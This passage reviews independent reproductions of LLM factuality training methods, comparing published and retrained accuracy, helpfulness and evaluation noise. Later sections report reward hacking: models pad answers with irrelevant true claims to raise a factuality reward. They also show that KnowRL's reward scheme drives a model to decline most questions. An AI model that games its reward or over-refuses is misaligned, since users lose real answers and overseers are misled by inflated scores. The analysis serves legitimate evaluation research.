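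## Whether the gains survive independent retraining

Almost all the results so far come from the people who designed the methods. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they call the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. They rebuilt each method from its paper, trained all five on the same model and gave them the same tests. The five are FLAME, FactAlign, the combined reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO), and two online methods, KnowRL and FAITH, that train on short questions with known answers.

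None of the five retrained methods fully matched its published results, and none substantially improved on the untrained model in the shared tests. The retraining followed some methods much more closely than others, and the results count more against those it followed closely.

### FLAME at its original size

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME's training data from public sources and retrained four Llama-2 70B models, which took 547 GPU hours. They scored accuracy on the same three kinds of fact-seeking prompt and measured win rates against their own version of standard training (second row).

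| Llama-2 70B model, published / retrained | Biographies | AlpacaEval, fact-seeking | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7 / 53.9 | 38.6 / 44.3 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 27.1 / 26.1 |
| Ordinary SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 42.3 / 51.6 | 41.6 / 43.7 | 52.9 / 51.5 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| Sorted SFT | 49.5 / 54.6 | 41.4 / 45.5 | 54.2 / 54.2 | 29.1 / 19.3 |
| Full FLAME | 47.9 / 54.2 | 48.7 / 46.2 | 58.9 / 50.9 | 51.2 / 37.7 |

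The retrained FLAME beat standard training by 2.6 points on biographies and 2.5 on the AlpacaEval prompts, compared with published gains of 5.6 and 7.1. On FAVA, it scored 0.6 points below standard training, compared with a published gain of 6.0.

Amatya and colleagues count the accuracy claim as reproduced, and note that their FLAME model's biography score of 54.2% is above the published 47.9%. But their ordinary SFT model also scored nine points above its published score, so the higher FLAME score means little. FLAME's lead over SFT is the fairer comparison, and it shrank by more than half, to 2.6 points. They give no error bars, so a lead of that size on 183 biographies could be partly chance.

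On biographies and FAVA, the finished model was also less precise than the sorted SFT model it started from, and on the AlpacaEval prompts it was only 0.7 points more precise. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar drop on biographies but clear gains on the other two sets. In the retraining, the factuality pairs at best offset the precision lost to the helpfulness pairs.

Standard preference training lowered precision on biographies by 2.3 points in the retraining, almost the same as the 2.4 points in the original. So the evidence that this problem exists is stronger than the evidence that FLAME solves it.

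### Why the helpfulness claim failed

The largest discrepancy is in the win rate. Lin and colleagues reported 51.2% and concluded that greater accuracy had not reduced helpfulness. The retrained model won 37.7% of comparisons, or 38.6% after the correction for length, so shorter answers explain little of the loss. The choice of prompts also explains little of it, because with 805 prompts the standard error is at most 1.8 points, and the uncorrected win rate is 12.3 points below 50%.

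Most of the loss occurred before preference training. In the original experiments, sorted SFT made the model slightly more helpful than ordinary SFT, with a win rate of 29.1% against 27.1%. In the retraining, it made the model clearly less helpful, at 19.3% against 26.1%.

Preference training then helped about as much as it had in the original. Odds (wins divided by losses) give a rough comparison, since win rates near the ends of the scale are hard to compare by subtraction. From sorted SFT to full FLAME, the odds rose from 0.24 to 0.61 in the retraining and from 0.41 to 1.05 in the published results, a factor of about 2.5 both times. The accuracy results also differ mainly at the SFT stage, where sorting raised biography precision by 0.7 points in the retraining and 4.8 in the published results.

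This helps in weighing the possible excuses for the poor result:

- **Substituted reward models.** Lin and colleagues did not release theirs, but the replacements follow the same design. The SFT model graded helpfulness in both cases, and a similar small Llama model checked the claims, though with a different search tool. Weak replacements would mainly harm preference training, which is the stage that worked about as well as before.
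- **A newer judge.** OpenAI has retired the original GPT-4 Turbo version, so a later one judged the answers. It gave ordinary SFT nearly the same win rate as the old judge had (26.1% against 27.1%). It could still dislike something particular to FLAME's answers, but it was not much harsher in general.
- **Different SFT data.** The original recipe mixed 1,630 examples of grading answers into the SFT data. The retrained sorted SFT model learned from the 3,200 prompts alone. It also learned from a fresh set of answers written by Llama-2 70B to the fact-seeking prompts.
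- **A single run.** Neither team trained any recipe twice, so nobody knows how far the win rate would move if someone repeated the training.

The SFT data are the most likely cause. If the pretrained model wrote its answers from the five examples slightly differently, hundreds of poorly formed answers could end up in the training set, and the resulting model would be a worse assistant without being more accurate. This is a guess, but it would fit both SFT results.

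Amatya and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause, and nobody else can without the original code or data. They wrote to the teams behind all five methods about the discrepancies, but only FAITH's team had replied by the time they published. Lin and colleagues do not seem to have published a response as of early October 2026, which is unsurprising given how new Amatya and colleagues' paper is.

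The failure matters to developers even if the rebuilt data caused it, because someone who carefully followed the published description at full size got a noticeably less helpful assistant. But the results don't show that sorting prompts is useless, because none of the four retrained models applied accuracy training to all prompts. Each either used the full SFT recipe or left out both of FLAME's changes.

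### FactAlign with and without its general data

FactAlign's code and trained models are public, so Amatya and colleagues could test the released Llama-3 8B model as well as retrain the method. They gave 190 fact-seeking prompts to the released model and the model it was trained from, and scored the answers in a single session.

| Llama-3 8B | Before FactAlign | Released FactAlign model |
|---|---|---|
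| Claims per answer | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Supported claims | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Unsupported claims | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Precision | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| F1@100 | 41.5 | 44.1 |

In the retest, F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2), compared with the 7.3 points Huang and Chen reported. The gain was 3.1 points when Wikipedia replaced web search as the evidence. The precision gain was much closer to the published figure, at 5.5 points compared with 6.6. Much of the published F1 gain had come from longer answers, but in the retest the released model's answers contained no more claims than before. This is the best independent result for any of the three long-answer methods, since the model made fewer false claims and slightly more true ones.

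Amatya and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for three rounds on the factuality data but left out the general preference data that FactAlign mixes in. F1@100 fell from 42.8 to 40.1, a loss of 2.6 points with an interval from 0.9 to 4.5. They rightly don't treat this as a refutation. Huang and Chen had run the same ablation for one round and also found no gain, with a score 0.4 points below the starting model's.

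Huang and Chen blamed repetitive output, but in the retraining the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. The answers got shorter but went from 7.7 to 10.0 claims per 100 words, and the added claims were more often unsupported than supported. The published explanation may therefore be incomplete. Both experiments still suggest that a small model trained only on factuality data gets no better at factual questions, and that the general data contribute to the gains.

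### A tenth of the online training

The FactGRPO result is the weakest evidence in the study. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1 8B for about 3,700 steps on 40 high-end graphics processors. Amatya and colleagues had two to three processors, ran 400 steps, and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model.

| | Biography precision | AlpacaEval precision, fact-seeking | Supported claims, biographies | Supported claims, AlpacaEval |
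|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published: before → after | 25.9 → 47.1 | 60.2 → 79.7 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 30.7 → 36.9 |
| Retrained: before → after | 35.8 → 36.9 | 61.9 → 64.7 | 12.1 → 10.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

Over the 400 steps, the average reward rose by only 0.014, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9. The model had barely started to learn what the reward was meant to teach. Amatya and colleagues predicted a small gain before they ran the evaluation, and they describe the result as a bound on what a tenth of the training budget can achieve, not on the method.

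Their first run also left out the relevance bonus by mistake. They reran it with the bonus and found no measurable difference on any test. This isn't evidence against the higher win rate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues got from the bonus, because training was so short and the comparison used accuracy scores instead of win rates.

Luo and colleagues also got almost no gain in precision from their version of the same reward. Two independent teams have failed to reproduce the large gains, but neither has shown that it trained for long enough.

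### One model and the same tests for every method

To compare the methods directly, Amatya and colleagues trained each one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, using LoRA adapters. The tests were 495 biographies, 253 fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts, the first 1,000 questions of SimpleQA (short factual questions that models often get wrong), and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They used VeriScore to check the long answers against web searches and GPT-4o to grade the short ones.

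The SimpleQA column gives the approximate number of right, wrong and declined answers out of 1,000, calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biography precision | AlpacaEval precision, fact-seeking | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 34 / 154 / 812 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 32 / 117 / 851 | 42.4% |
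| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 32 / 155 / 813 | 43.5% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 52 / 534 / 414 | 23.1% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 32 / 146 / 822 | 40.3% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 49 / 951 / 0 | 17.0% |

FLAME's precision did not differ significantly from the untrained model's on either set of long answers. Its recall was significantly lower on both, falling from 47.2% to 43.6% on biographies and from 68.1% to 65.3% on the AlpacaEval prompts.

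On SimpleQA, FLAME's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, because it declined 39 more questions. Amatya and colleagues rightly warn that a model can raise this figure simply by declining more often, but here the extra refusals replaced 37 wrong answers and only two right ones. A user who dislikes confident errors might think that a decent exchange, though the model had few right answers to lose.

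This test departs from FLAME's recipe in several ways. FLAME's central idea is that a model learns fact-seeking answers from its own writing, but Amatya and colleagues reused the SFT data from the 70B retraining, so the 8B model learned from answers written by a much larger, older model. By FLAME's argument, that should encourage false claims. The starting point also differed, since FLAME was designed for a pretrained model with no chat training.

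There is also direct evidence that the training failed to increase the reward it optimized for. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, and the FLAME model's answers scored significantly lower on FLAME's length-adjusted reward than the untrained model's did. If training on a reward doesn't increase that reward, the test results can't show whether increasing it would make a model more accurate.

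FactGRPO's SFT stage lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.6% to 23.6% before any online training. That stage uses data released by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues to teach the model to reason before answering. The trained model used the required format in 83% of biographies but in fewer than 1% of TruthfulQA answers. Its SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the untrained model's, and more than three times as many of them were wrong. Training only on long fact-seeking questions might therefore change how a model handles short ones, and the long-answer scores would not show the change.

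Amatya and colleagues also conclude that online and offline training perform alike. The shared test can't show whether this is true, because the main online method for long answers received a tenth of its full training.

### What the accuracy scores miss

All the long-answer results above depend on VeriScore. Amatya and colleagues tested how much its scores change when the model's answers stay the same, and some of the changes were much larger than the effects of training.

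A language model judged whether each supported claim answered the prompt. Dropping the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the AlpacaEval prompts. One FactGRPO answer about a garden designer called Diego Suarez included a disclaimer that the model had no information about him and a general description of what garden designers do. It earned 0.93 on the accuracy term of the reward.

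Amatya and colleagues call the addition of irrelevant but true claims reward hacking, because the reward grows with the number of such claims. Their data don't show that training caused it. Such claims appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, the low end of the range for models that gave long answers (36% to 46%). The reward would favor padding, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found in their own early runs, but the model is unlikely to have learned to pad in 400 steps at a nearly flat reward.

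When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web searches, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. The untrained model's score fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The models' ranking also changed. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from below the untrained model to above it, although only FactGRPO's lead was significant. FLAME's training rewards agreement with Wikipedia, so a test against Wikipedia should suit it better than one against the web.

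Two scoring runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. This kind of noise nearly hid the gain of the released FactAlign model. When Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, its F1@100 changed by 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +5.0. They first measured FactAlign's gain by comparing scores from separate sessions, and the 2.7 points they found could have been noise. The gain became convincing only when they scored FactAlign and its baseline together.

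F1@K also depends on $K$, the expected number of claims. The untrained model's biographies score 0.44 if $K$ is 5 and 0.33 if it is 29. In the shared test, FactGRPO had one small but significant gain of 0.017 in F1, on biographies after the relevance filter. The gain was no longer significant when $K$ was raised from 20 to 23.

FAITH has the highest biography precision in the shared test because it answers in about three words, with an average of 0.4 supported claims per answer. On the AlpacaEval prompts, its precision is 10.1% if answers with no claims count as zero and 78.1% if they are left out. KnowRL's released model has the same problem on short questions, because its reported accuracy excludes refusals. On 500 SimpleQA questions, that accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% with training, but the share of questions the model declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from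 nine to two.

KnowRL's reward helps explain the refusals. It gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $3p-1$ points on average. Declining therefore scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds, which is nearly always the case on questions as hard as SimpleQA's.

### An audit of 300 claims

Two annotators checked 300 items that VeriScore had extracted as claims and found that 24 were not claims. They also judged whether VeriScore's verdicts on the claims were right. Each worked alone, using the search results and without seeing the automatic labels.

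The annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, which limits how well any automatic checker could do. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore matched their judgment 84% of the time. Most of its errors were rejections of claims that the search results did support. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

The effect on absolute scores could be large. If those rates held for every claim, the untrained model's measured precision of 35.1% on biographies would correspond to a true figure of about

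$$0.97 \times 0.351 + 0.35 \times 0.649 \approx 0.57.$$

This is only an illustration, because it leaves out the claims the annotators disagreed about, which were probably the hard ones. But it suggests that published precision scores for obscure subjects may make models look considerably worse than they are. A model trained against a checker like this also loses reward for many true claims, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to leave those claims out.

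The relevance labels had a similar bias. The annotators agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the real drop in precision from irrelevant claims may be just over half the reported drop.

The audit is small, and both annotators were co-authors of the paper. With 50 claims per method, it can't show whether VeriScore's error rate differs between methods. Amatya and colleagues accept that their flat results don't rule out accuracy gains that these scores miss.

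### Factuality methods as baselines in other papers

Other teams have retrained these methods as baselines to compare with their own. These teams may not have tuned the baselines well, so a gain that still appears is fairly believable.

Gu and colleagues built a version of FLAME to compare with Mask-DPO, using their own fact-seeking questions and Llama-3.1 8B. Their version raised the share of sentences judged true from 49.2% to 63.0%. That was higher than the 56.8% from Tian and colleagues' method, but lower than the results from ordinary DPO and Mask-DPO. The gain is far larger than any Amatya and colleagues found on the same family of models, perhaps partly because the test questions resembled the training questions.

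Tian and colleagues' method, which trains only on factuality pairs, has done well elsewhere. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024) applied it as a baseline to two finished chat models and tested them on FActScore's biography prompts.

| Chat model | Correct / wrong claims, before | Correct / wrong claims, after | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 10.7 / 17.0 | 11.2 / 12.9 | 38.6% → 46.6% |
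| Llama-3 8B | 17.8 / 17.2 | 18.8 / 13.3 | 51.0% → 58.5% |

Both models made fewer false claims without losing true ones. Llama-2 gained 8.0 points, close to the 8.3 that Tian and colleagues reported when they applied their training to the Llama-2 chat model, even though the test subjects and the checker were different. Yuan and colleagues also got gains on biographies with DPO.

Several teams have improved accuracy with factuality pairs when the training and test prompts were of the same kind. None of these baseline tests included creative prompts, used a classifier or measured a win rate on general requests. The 70B retraining by Amatya and colleagues is still the only independent check of FLAME's claim that the gain comes with no loss of helpfulness.
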